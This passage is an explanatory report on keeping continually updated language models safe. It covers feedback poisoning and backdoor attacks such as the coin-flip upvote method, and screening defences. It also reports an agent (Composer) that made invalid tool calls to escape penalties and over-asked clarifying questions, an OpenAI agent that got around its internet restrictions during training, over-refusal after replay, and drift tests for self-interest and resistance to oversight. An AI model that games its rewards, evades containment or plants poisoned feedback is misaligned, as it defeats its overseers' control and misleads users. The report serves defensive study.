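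The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The attacker needed about the same number of documents for the smallest and largest models, even though 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

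Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. Weekly fine-tuning also differs from pretraining, although Souly and colleagues ran smaller fine-tuning experiments that are closer to a delayed pipeline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. However, the attacker in these experiments could write entire training examples, including the model's answers. The study also didn't establish whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened them.

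*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only a text box and voting buttons, which any ordinary user has. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true sentence for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the false sentence whenever it comes up. Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. The model then chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. This rose to 65% when the attacker had also added the target question to the coin-flip prompt. In a test with false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned items with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the success rate from 34% to 73%.

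The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. False facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers until half of 10,000 items were poisoned, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned items, the model switched off a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions, probably because it could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make that pattern more likely. These experiments used small open models and trained them on unfiltered feedback, so they don't show how well the attack would work against a screened pipeline.

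Users sometimes give harmful feedback without intending to poison the training data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user persuaded a model to ignore its safety rules and then praised its answer. A screen that keeps well-rated answers would keep this one, so the developer has to check the answer as well as the rating.

### Screens in order of cost

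The cheapest screens should run first, because they leave fewer items for the expensive ones.

The developer first records the account, product and date behind each item, and drops data from people who haven't agreed to training. It also drops conversations from known evaluators, so that the model doesn't learn to recognise their tests. Meta runs privacy and safety checks before every other step, including human annotation, so that annotators don't read users' personal details.

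Checking the source early is also a security measure. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory for AI agents that run on a user's own device. When the memory admitted entries by estimated usefulness, poisoned entries scored as useful and succeeded about 80% of the time, so the filter did no better than keeping everything. Adding a penalty for doubtful origin reduced the success rate to zero for every attack size from two to fifteen entries. The test involved stored notes rather than model weights, and the protection weakened when the attacker forged the origin. A source check would do less against poisoned votes like those in *LLM Hypnosis*, because they come from ordinary accounts.

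The next step is to screen for duplicates. Meta's system converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups nearby prompts and discards some from each group. If 300 people report the removed library function, training on 300 copies of the correction is unnecessary. But before discarding any, the developer should count the reports and check which accounts sent them, since a large group may be either a common complaint or a coordinated campaign. An attacker can also use a language model to write 300 versions that differ enough to get past the duplicate filter.

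Caps limit how much any one source can contribute. Meta allows no single AI character to supply more than 3% of the conversations, so that popular characters don't dominate. Nie and colleagues don't describe a cap on each account, the kind that would hinder an attacker. A percentage would be a poor basis for such a cap, given the finding that the absolute number of poisoned items matters most. In a set of 100,000, 3% is 3,000 items, or twelve times the 250 poisoned items in the pretraining study. If each account can contribute five items a week, an attacker needs 50 accounts to place 250 items in one week, or ten accounts to do it in five weeks. Accepting data only from accounts at least a month old slows the attacker further. Account caps also restrict heavy users, who may well send the best corrections.

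Anomaly checks look for items or batches that differ from the usual pattern, such as a sudden rise in upvotes on one topic or many new accounts asking about the same company. The coin-flip attack leaves an obvious trace because the attacker has to write the false sentence into the prompt for the model to repeat. A filter could flag upvoted replies that mostly copy the prompt. It would also flag replies to harmless requests, such as correcting the spelling in a letter, so a person or a second model would have to sort them.

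Meta filters out pairs of preferred and rejected answers that differ too much in stylistic features such as length or number of emojis. Otherwise the reward model, which scores answers during training, may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Meta also gets its main reward from trained annotators and uses user behaviour only as an extra signal. This limits what an attacker can do with votes alone, but annotators cost money and take time.

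Theory suggests that checks between batches have limits. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) model learning as a series of tasks, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their earlier values. No defence succeeds if the attacker can poison a fixed proportion of the tasks with distortions of any size. Defence is possible if attacks are rare, because comparing tasks can then expose them, or if each attack can do only limited damage. This supports using both anomaly checks and caps, although the theory covers a simplified kind of learning and doesn't provide a cap for a chatbot.

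An attacker can also watch each release and adjust the next batch of poison. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against such adaptive attacks and applies them to a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness. That model was a simple weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model, so the guarantees are some way from covering a modern assistant. The delayed pipeline slows an adaptive attacker. With weekly releases and a seven-day hold, the attacker waits at least a week, instead of a few hours, to learn whether a batch worked.

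Human review comes after the automatic checks because random sampling finds so little. If 250 bad items are hidden among 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 2.5 of them on average and has about a 92% chance of containing at least one. But the reviewers must also recognise it, and a false claim about share prices or a line of insecure code can look ordinary. If they recognise one bad item in five, the chance of catching any falls to about 39%. At a minute per item, the review takes almost 17 hours.

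Suppose instead that the automatic checks flag 2,000 items, including 200 of the bad ones. The same 1,000 reviews would cover about 100 bad items, and even weak reviewers would recognise around 20. Finding any bad item should prompt a search for related items from the same accounts or on the same topic, since removing one leaves 249 in place.

### Reject on negative impact

The screen that takes the most compute measures how the data affect a model. The developer trains one model with a batch and one without it, and drops the batch if the model trained with it does worse on held-out tests.

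The method comes from research on spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learned which words were typical of spam. They assumed an organisation retrained it periodically, such as weekly, on the email it received. In a "dictionary attack", the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate messages. When attack emails made up 1% of the training set, the strongest practical version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

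Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tested each new message separately. They drew 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from the existing pool, trained the filter with and without the new message, and averaged the change in errors over five such trials. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly accepted legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

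Ten tiny training runs per message are practical for a spam filter but not for a language model. Suppose a short fine-tuning run takes 10 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. Testing 100,000 items one at a time would take about a million GPU-hours. If the developer divides them into 100 batches of 1,000, it needs one run for each batch and one baseline run without new data, which take 1,010 GPU-hours. Doing each run three times to reduce the effect of chance brings the total to 3,030.

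A pipeline can avoid most of the runs needed to test each batch separately by testing the whole set first and testing parts of it only if performance falls. If one batch causes all the damage, repeatedly splitting a set of up to 128 batches in half will find it within seven rounds, or about 14 runs. This method fails when several batches are bad or when the damage is too small to distinguish from chance.

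How the developer forms batches also affects whether screening catches an attack. If the developer shuffles 250 bad items across 100 batches, each batch gets two or three, which is probably too few to stand out. Grouping items by account age, region or topic is more likely to concentrate an attack in one batch.

The test can also reject good data. If the held-out questions about the programmer's library still list the removed function as the right answer, a batch that contains the correction will appear harmful. Staff should therefore check which answers got worse before they discard a batch. They should also keep the screening questions separate from the holdout set for the final gate. If they choose data by its effect on the gate's questions, the candidate's score there will overstate how well it performs on other questions.

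The more serious weakness is that poisoned data may not change how the model answers the test questions. Nelson and colleagues found this with a "focused attack", in which a company tries to block a competitor's bid by sending spam that contains the competitor's name and products. Their defence couldn't distinguish these messages from ordinary spam, because they damaged the filtering of a future email that wasn't in the test pool. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's decision on 60% of targets.

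A backdoor in a language model is an extreme case of the same problem. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. *LLM Hypnosis* gives a similar result for false facts. When Hillel and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the training set, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal in 97% of multiple-choice trials, but its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Reject on negative impact would keep this batch unless the test asked about that animal. The method is useful against broad damage, including accidental damage from a broken data feed, but finding hidden behaviour in a finished model needs other methods.

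### How screens change what the model learns

Even without poisoning from outside, if a screen removes certain outcomes from the data, the model can learn to produce those outcomes to avoid a penalty.

Cursor had a problem with screening while training its model Composer on live use, in a loop that can release a new version every few hours. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples were discarded and it never received a negative reward for them.

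Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, so the model does better by making a broken call, which is discarded. The same is true of every task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

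The second case involved no discarded data. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues write that, left unchecked, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. They caught the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits, but they don't publish the new formula. One option would be a small penalty for each question. At −0.1, on the same scale as before, asking would have a higher expected reward than editing only when the chance of a successful edit was below 45%.

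Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want working code and will object, which turns each attempt into a bug report. This seems right for faults that users recognise. But a model that asks an unnecessary question may just look careful. In this case, monitoring revealed the problem. Cursor doesn't say how long either behaviour lasted or how many users it affected.

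The same risk applies to other screens. A safety filter that deletes harmful answers from the training data also prevents training from penalising them. The developer can keep the harmful text out of ordinary training but still record the answer as a failure, or write a safe answer to the same request and train on that. The developer should also track how much data each screen discards for each type of task. If invalid tool calls rise from 1% to 4% on hard tasks and stay flat on easy ones, the model may be learning to avoid penalties by making invalid calls.

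A hold can miss failures that appear after it ends. If the developer counts a model's code edit as successful when nobody has reverted it within seven days, code that breaks on day ten still earns the full reward. Over many updates, the model could come to favour work that fails late. The developer can reduce this risk by rechecking a sample of old edits after 60 days and adding the late failures to the next training batch as negative examples.

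## Training a candidate without losing earlier behaviour

Training on even a clean batch of data can damage unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network does not have separate weights for each skill, and the weights that produce a refusal also help to produce code and summaries. Training changes these weights to reduce errors on the examples it is given. If those examples are all about software libraries, errors on German summaries or requests for malware are not measured, so training may alter weights that those behaviours depend on.

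Further training may be especially likely to weaken refusals because they seem to depend on a small part of the model's computation. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In another study it cites, researchers nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open models by removing a single direction from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Other researchers dispute that a single direction fully explains refusals.

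In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Other researchers later reproduced the result on more models, including the Mistral-7B family. Researchers now mostly study which remedy to use and what its drawbacks are.

### Replaying old examples

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested it on two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained each model in turn on completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, all harmless tasks, with 5,000 examples for each. They tried all six task orders and gave the models 240 harmful requests as training progressed.

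Without replay, the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on average, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Both models ended worse than they started whatever order the batches came in, but the size of the increase varied widely. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, while sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. The effect of a batch therefore depends on what the model learned before it, and a developer can't assume that data which did no harm earlier will do none later. Training only on code, in three successive batches totalling 5,000 examples, also raised the rates, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

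For replay, the researchers added the same 500 examples to each task, about 9% of the total. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. A model can learn from such examples in two ways. In supervised replay, it learns to reproduce the written answers. In distillation, it learns to match the original model's logits, the scores that model gave to every possible next token. The quantity that training minimises is

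L = L(new task) + β · L(written answers) + α · L(distance from the original logits)

Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions. The table shows averages over three of the six orders. Its harmless requests are difficult ones that resemble unsafe requests.

| Training | Mistral: complied with harmful | Mistral: refused harmless | Llama: complied with harmful | Llama: refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
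| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay made Mistral far less willing to help with harmful requests than it was originally, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless ones. Llama already refused most of those, and supervised replay raised its refusals on an easier set of harmless requests from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults.

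A routine update should usually leave refusals unchanged, so distillation looks like the better default when the incumbent's refusals are already acceptable. If they aren't, the developer should correct them in a separate, planned change. The developer should probably copy from the same approved checkpoint each time, because small errors could accumulate if each candidate copied the one before it.

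Scores on the new tasks barely reflected these differences. Mistral's final code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions, while its compliance with harmful requests ranged from 1% to about 70%. A developer who tested only the new skill would have judged the four versions about equally good.

How much old data to mix in remains unclear, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 old examples. They tried an even split between harmful and harmless requests on Mistral, in two training orders. Wrongful refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6. *In-Cell Learning* tested replay for facts. With replay, a model retained 84.8% of what it had learned from the original batch after five later updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. The same study found that replaying a fixed set of general text was worse than replaying none, because the model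 memorised it. A fixed set worked well for refusals, perhaps because refusing is a simpler pattern to maintain. A developer could start with one old example for every ten new ones, draw new general text each time, and add more old examples if retention falls.

The replay study used small models, automated judges and a fixed set of harmful requests. An attacker who keeps rewording a request might succeed more often than the requests in the study did.

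### Continuing from the incumbent or starting again

In the replay study, each round of training started from the model produced by the previous round. A developer can instead start each round from the same base model and train it on all the data accepted so far. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions.

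The FailBank system collects data while a robot works in a simulator. A separate safety program calculates how it would correct each movement to avoid touching nearby objects, but doesn't intervene. FailBank stores the useful corrections together with successful movements that needed no correction, which serve as a kind of replay. After each round, it trains a fresh adapter on the original base model using all the data stored so far.

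The candidate must then pass a guard on held-out records. The guard compares the candidate's prediction error with the base model's and measures how much its first movements differ from the base model's. Both must stay within fixed limits. If the candidate fails, FailBank discards the adapter and keeps the previous model in service. Because the guard measures distance from the base, a long series of small changes can't add up to more than the limit. This also limits how much the robot can learn before someone approves a new base.

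Across ten tasks, the average success rate rose from 66.0% to 74.5% for one model and from 47.5% to 54.4% for another. The penalty for unwanted contact by the robot fell by 35.6% and 23.8%, respectively. All the training data came from one of the ten tasks. These averages are for the whole procedure, so they don't measure the guard's contribution separately.

FailBank keeps the stored data even when a candidate fails, which would be risky in a pipeline fed by users. If a poisoned batch caused the failure, the next candidate would train on it again. The developer should look for the responsible batch before training another candidate.

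Starting again lets staff leave poisoned items out of the next candidate's training data once they find them, as they can with items covered by late deletion requests. The developer can also shuffle the data from all weeks together, which removes the effect of order.

The drawback of refitting is that it requires much more training. With 100,000 accepted items a week, continuing from the incumbent means training on 5.2 million items over a year. Refitting every week on everything collected so far means training on 100,000 items in week one, 200,000 in week two, and 137.8 million over the year, 26.5 times as many. A compromise is to continue from the incumbent in most weeks and refit every 13 weeks. This requires training on 17.8 million items, about 3.4 times as many as never refitting, and limits how long a bad item can influence the model after staff find it.

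### Choosing which weights may change

The developer also has to decide which weights should store new knowledge. Training all of them allows the most learning but also the most forgetting. Earlier research found that LoRA, the common adapter described above, learns less than full fine-tuning but forgets less.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compares adapters with a third option, the N-gram memory table. Some recent models look up the last two or three tokens of the text in a large built-in table of numbers. Wu used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51 billion more in a table of 320 million rows. If the developer updates only the table, the model produces exactly the same output as before for any text that uses none of the changed rows.

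Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples for each. One version changed only table rows, a second kept training a shared adapter, and a third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the main weights before starting the next. Wu then measured how far the model's internal representations of unrelated maths and code problems had moved from the original.

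| Result after seven languages | Table rows | Shared adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement on maths problems | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Movement on code problems | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Maths problems solved, of 128 (originally 71) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Accuracy across the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The table disturbed the rest of the model least. Its movement on maths problems reached about 25% after the first language and hardly grew afterwards. Only 0.21% of the rows changed, and a developer could inspect and restore those. But the table learned difficult languages poorly. It got 6 of 64 Navajo test words right immediately after training, against 23 for either kind of adapter. Training on later languages also overwrote rows that earlier ones needed, including rows for the prompt wording that every example shared.

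Merged adapters changed the general representations a lot but gave the best results on the seven languages and on maths, so a large internal change is not always harmful. The maths gain probably owes much to formatting, because the grader could parse more of the answers. The best predictor of how much the model forgot a language was how much its representations changed on that language's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85). A general benchmark would not detect this forgetting, so the developer needs to keep some test cases from every past update, as the retention check in *The Frontier Must Grow* does.

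Wu recommends writing new knowledge only into the table, and merging adapters at most occasionally, offline, after full regression tests. A gated weekly release is close to that offline step, so the results reasonably support using merged adapters there, with a periodic return to the base to stop changes from accumulating. The evidence is thin, however, because Wu tested only one order of languages, ran it once, and didn't test refusals.

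### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

In-cell learning stores new knowledge in the rounding error of a compressed model. Developers often release models in 4-bit form, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes and multiplies the code's value by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Suppose three adjacent codes stand for 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. A weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, and that interval is its cell. An in-cell update may move the weight to 0.23 but never to 0.26.

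The method enforces this with a formula. The weight that the model uses is

w = a + m · tanh(u)

where a is the value in the released file, m is the distance from a to the nearer edge of the cell (less a small margin), and u is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training can't push w out of the cell. The update itself is a separate file.

*In-Cell Learning* proves that rounding the updated weights with the original scales reproduces the released codes exactly. The proof requires fixed scales and enough numerical precision to keep the stored weights off the edges of their cells. In practice, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update in each of two long runs.

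The proof covers the model's file but not its behaviour. The updated model gives different answers from the released one, and the researchers explicitly don't claim that the original test results still apply. When they wrote six sets of facts into a model with 8 billion parameters, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text, fell from 67.7 to 54.0. The same training without cells lowered the score by a similar 14.5 points, so the cells did not protect that ability. They did preserve the file, whereas without them 29% of the weights moved far enough to change their codes.

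The model retained most of what it had learned when the researchers combined replay with periodic renewal of the cells. At the end of two runs, it retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. However, it learned less from later sets. In one run, it recalled 76% of the first set just after training on it, but only 38% of the sixth just after training on that one.

This gives a delayed pipeline an exact way to remove an update, and it keeps the base fixed so that an auditor can verify it. The gate must still test the base and the update together. As with an adapter, the release record must identify both, because the base file's fingerprint doesn't change when an update is added.

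It isn't clear how long such a system can keep being updated. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiments, each update typically left 78% to 85% of the remaining room in the cells. The developer can make new room by rounding the updated weights into a new file, but that file counts as a new release and needs its own approval. The rounding lowered benchmark scores by an average of 0.8 points. Over nine renewals, the scales grew by a third and didn't settle, so the researchers leave open whether the process can repeat indefinitely. They also haven't yet run an updated model as efficiently as an ordinary 4-bit one.

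### Measuring behavioural drift

Any training method will probably leave some behavioural drift, and small changes in test scores are hard to interpret. Suppose the incumbent declines to seek extra access in 95% of test cases and the candidate declines in 92%. The candidate's behaviour may have changed, or the gap may be random variation that could also appear if the same checkpoint were tested twice.

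Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats this as a measurement problem. The instrument covers three dimensions: self-interest (whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs), acceptance of oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified), and compliance with harmful requests. The first two each have 30 questions in six wordings, and the third has 35 single questions. Another AI model labels the answers.

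Kaplan first measured the noise floor by asking the same model every question twice. On self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The smallest drift that the instrument would detect four times out of five is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned in writing before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen with reasoning switched off. On harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, which is much too coarse for a weekly gate without more questions.

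Kaplan tested how the instrument responds to real drift by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that was subtly harmful. To separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general, Kaplan compared the results with those of a model trained on correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Qwen's share of acceptable answers.

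| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Oversight, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |

A model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as one trained on none when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer acceptable answers on self-interest. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this drift. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning towards a bad answer and then hiding it, but doesn't settle why reasoning has this effect. Many companies shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the gate should test a candidate in every reasoning setting that users will get.

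The pass rule should also apply to each dimension separately. In a preliminary trial with seven dimensions, Kaplan's overall score didn't change even though some of its parts did. The chosen dimensions can still miss a problem, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that passed its formal tests. Kaplan's questions also look like tests, so a model that had learned to recognise tests, as CodeBot might, could make the whole method fail. The most test-like questions showed at least as much drift as the others, which is mildly reassuring for these two small models.

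Reading the model's internal activations avoids dependence on its answers, but the readings are hard to interpret. In Qwen, a measure associated with power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful training content, even at levels where reasoning hid the change in behaviour. But training on correct medical advice had already moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful content did afterwards. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar mismatch for refusals. In Mistral, distillation left the refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, where 1 means identical. Supervised replay changed the direction much more, to a similarity of 0.718, yet led to far fewer harmful answers. An unusual internal reading is a good reason to run more tests, but a poor basis for deciding whether a candidate passes.

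### Retesting the monitors

An update to the main model can also break an unchanged monitoring classifier. Some of these classifiers use the model's embeddings as input because this takes less compute than processing the text again. They are trained on one checkpoint's embeddings, and the next checkpoint may represent the same text differently.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments and then artificially shifted the embeddings. The shift reduced how often a classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one from about 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of its mistakes. A dashboard that tracked confidence would have shown only a modest drop even though the classifier had stopped working.

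Sahoo and colleagues describe the shift that caused this as about 2%, or one degree, but their formula for random noise implies a much larger one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by roughly 31 degrees. Real updates can produce movement on that scale. In Wu's experiment, a single round of adapter training moved the representations of maths problems by about 45%. A real update doesn't move embeddings at random, so it might harm a classifier either more or less than this simulation did.

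Before release, the developer can check whether the classifier still works by running it on labelled examples with the candidate's embeddings. If its accuracy has fallen, the classifier needs retraining on those embeddings. The developer should then put the model and classifier through the gate together and, if necessary, roll them back together. A classifier that reads only text is unaffected by changes in the embeddings, though it too may become less accurate if the new model phrases harmful answers differently.

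### Harm during training

A release gate protects users from a bad candidate, but it doesn't limit what a model does during training. When a developer fine-tunes on stored conversations, the model only predicts text and has little chance to affect anything. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model may run programs, open files and send network requests thousands of times before there is a candidate to test. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, which no release gate could have prevented.

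FailBank's design deliberately carries a similar risk. Its safety program only observes while the robot gathers data, so the robot makes every contact that the program would have prevented. Knocking over a bottle does no harm in a simulator, but with a real arm near people, the developer would need to let the safety program intervene. The data would then no longer show what the robot does on its own.

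Training runs that let a model act therefore need their own containment. The training environment should have no network access by default and no credentials that work elsewhere, and someone outside the training team should be able to stop the run. Routine corrections, such as the programmer's note about a removed function, don't require the model to act, so a developer can avoid much of the risk by using supervised fine-tuning for them.

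## How many test cases one approval needs

With a small test set, a candidate may pass or fail the gate by luck. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of questions, their scores on a 500-question test differ by two percentage points or more about one time in six. The number of cases needed depends on how small a loss the developer wants to detect, how sure it wants to be, and how often it has already used the same cases.

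### Turning "no worse" into a rule

No finite test can show that two models are exactly equal, so the developer must define "no worse" with three numbers. The margin is the largest loss of accuracy the developer will accept. The error tolerance, ε, is how far the test result may be from the true value. The reliability, 1 − δ, is the probability that the result stays within that tolerance. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that reads such rules from a short script and calculates how many labelled cases the developer must supply.

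The developer also has to choose whether to avoid rejecting good candidates or approving bad ones. With a margin of one point and a tolerance of one point, a strict gate passes a candidate only if every plausible value of its true loss is within the margin. The candidate must therefore score at least as well as the incumbent, and one that is exactly as good will fail about half the time. A lenient gate passes any candidate whose true loss might be within the margin, so a candidate can pass with a score almost two points below the incumbent's, and its true loss may be almost three points. A smaller tolerance reduces both problems but requires more test cases.

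The basic sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent cases, each scored between 0 and 1, the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of one point (ε = 0.01) and 99.99% reliability (δ = 0.0001), ln(1/δ) is 9.21 and 2ε² is 0.0002, so the developer needs about 46,000 labelled cases. Halving the tolerance quadruples this to 184,000. Raising reliability adds far fewer cases, about 11,500 to go from 99.9% to 99.99% at the one-point tolerance.

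### What it costs to reuse a test set

Few developers could label 46,000 new cases for every candidate. If they test 32 candidates on the same set, any of the 32 tests could give a wrong result by chance, so δ/32 must replace δ in the formula. The set then needs about 63,000 cases, provided that the people building the candidates never learn the results.

If they do learn whether each candidate passed, they can use that information to build the next one. A developer might keep every change that passed and drop every change that failed. After 32 rounds, some of the surviving changes may suit these particular questions without making the model better. Each result splits the possible futures in two, so 32 results allow 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, different histories. Nobody knows in advance which will occur, so the guarantee has to cover the candidates in all of them:

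n = (ln(1/δ) + 32 ln 2) / (2ε²) ≈ 157,000

Each revealed bit therefore requires about 3,500 labelled cases. More detailed feedback needs a larger test set. If developers saw each score to the nearest whole point, each test would have 101 possible results instead of two, and by the same argument the set would need about 784,000 cases.

A release gate's results are hard to keep secret because staff can see which candidates reach users. The next candidate is also often trained from the last model that passed, so it depends on earlier results even if nobody tries to exploit them. The figure of 157,000 is therefore more relevant than 63,000, though it is probably too cautious because it allows for a different candidate for every possible history of results.

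Renggli and colleagues offer a compromise in which the developer retires the test set as soon as a candidate passes. While the set is in use, every earlier candidate tested on it must have failed, so 63,000 cases are enough. This suits a gate that few candidates pass. If a quarter of candidates pass, each set lasts for about four candidates on average.

A test set built for 32 uses lasts more than seven months if the pipeline tests one candidate a week, but only 160 hours, or less than a week, if it tests one every five hours.

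### Testing only where the models differ

The figures so far are for measuring one model's accuracy, but a gate has to compare two models. The basic method in ease.ml/ci measures each model to within half a point, which raises the requirement for 32 tests to about 267,000 cases if the results are hidden and 642,000 if they are revealed.

Renggli and colleagues reduce this by using the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which the candidate and the incumbent give different outputs. If the models differ on at most 10% of cases, the difference in their correctness is exactly zero on the other 90%, so chance affects the comparison much less. Bennett's inequality takes this into account:

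n = (ln H + ln(4/δ)) / (p · h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

Here p is the limit on the disagreement rate and H is the number of tests. The formula uses ln H if the test results are hidden and H ln 2 if they are revealed. When p is 0.1 and the other values are as before, the denominator is 0.000484, and the developer needs about 29,000 cases for 32 tests with hidden results, or about 67,700 with revealed results.

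The test also needs fewer labels, because people have to label only the cases where the two models disagree, which are at most a tenth of the total. When both models give the same answer, it can't favour either of them, whether or not it is right.

| Cases needed for a tolerance of one point at 99.99% reliability | One test | 32 tests, results hidden | 32 tests, results revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
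| One model's accuracy | 46,100 | 63,400 | 157,000 |
| Difference between two models | 198,000 | 267,400 | 641,700 |
| The same, if they disagree on at most 10% | 21,900 | 29,000 | 67,700 |
| Labels per update, if people label only disagreements | 2,188 | 2,900 | 6,800 |

Renggli and colleagues published the figure of 2,188 labels per update, using a formula with no term for reusing the test set. The other two figures in the last row add that term. Renggli and colleagues estimate that 2,188 labels take about three hours at five seconds each. That pace is realistic for simple classification, such as their demonstration, in which eight successive models sorted messages by emotion. Checking an assistant's answer takes longer, and at a minute each, 2,188 labels take 36 hours.

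### What the disagreement rate cannot show

The disagreement rate doesn't show whether a change is for the better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared an open model from Meta with compressed versions of itself on about 25,000 questions, and counted "flips", cases where one version was right and the other wrong. Running the same model again flipped 1.3% of the scores, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%, because of small rounding errors. One compressed version flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

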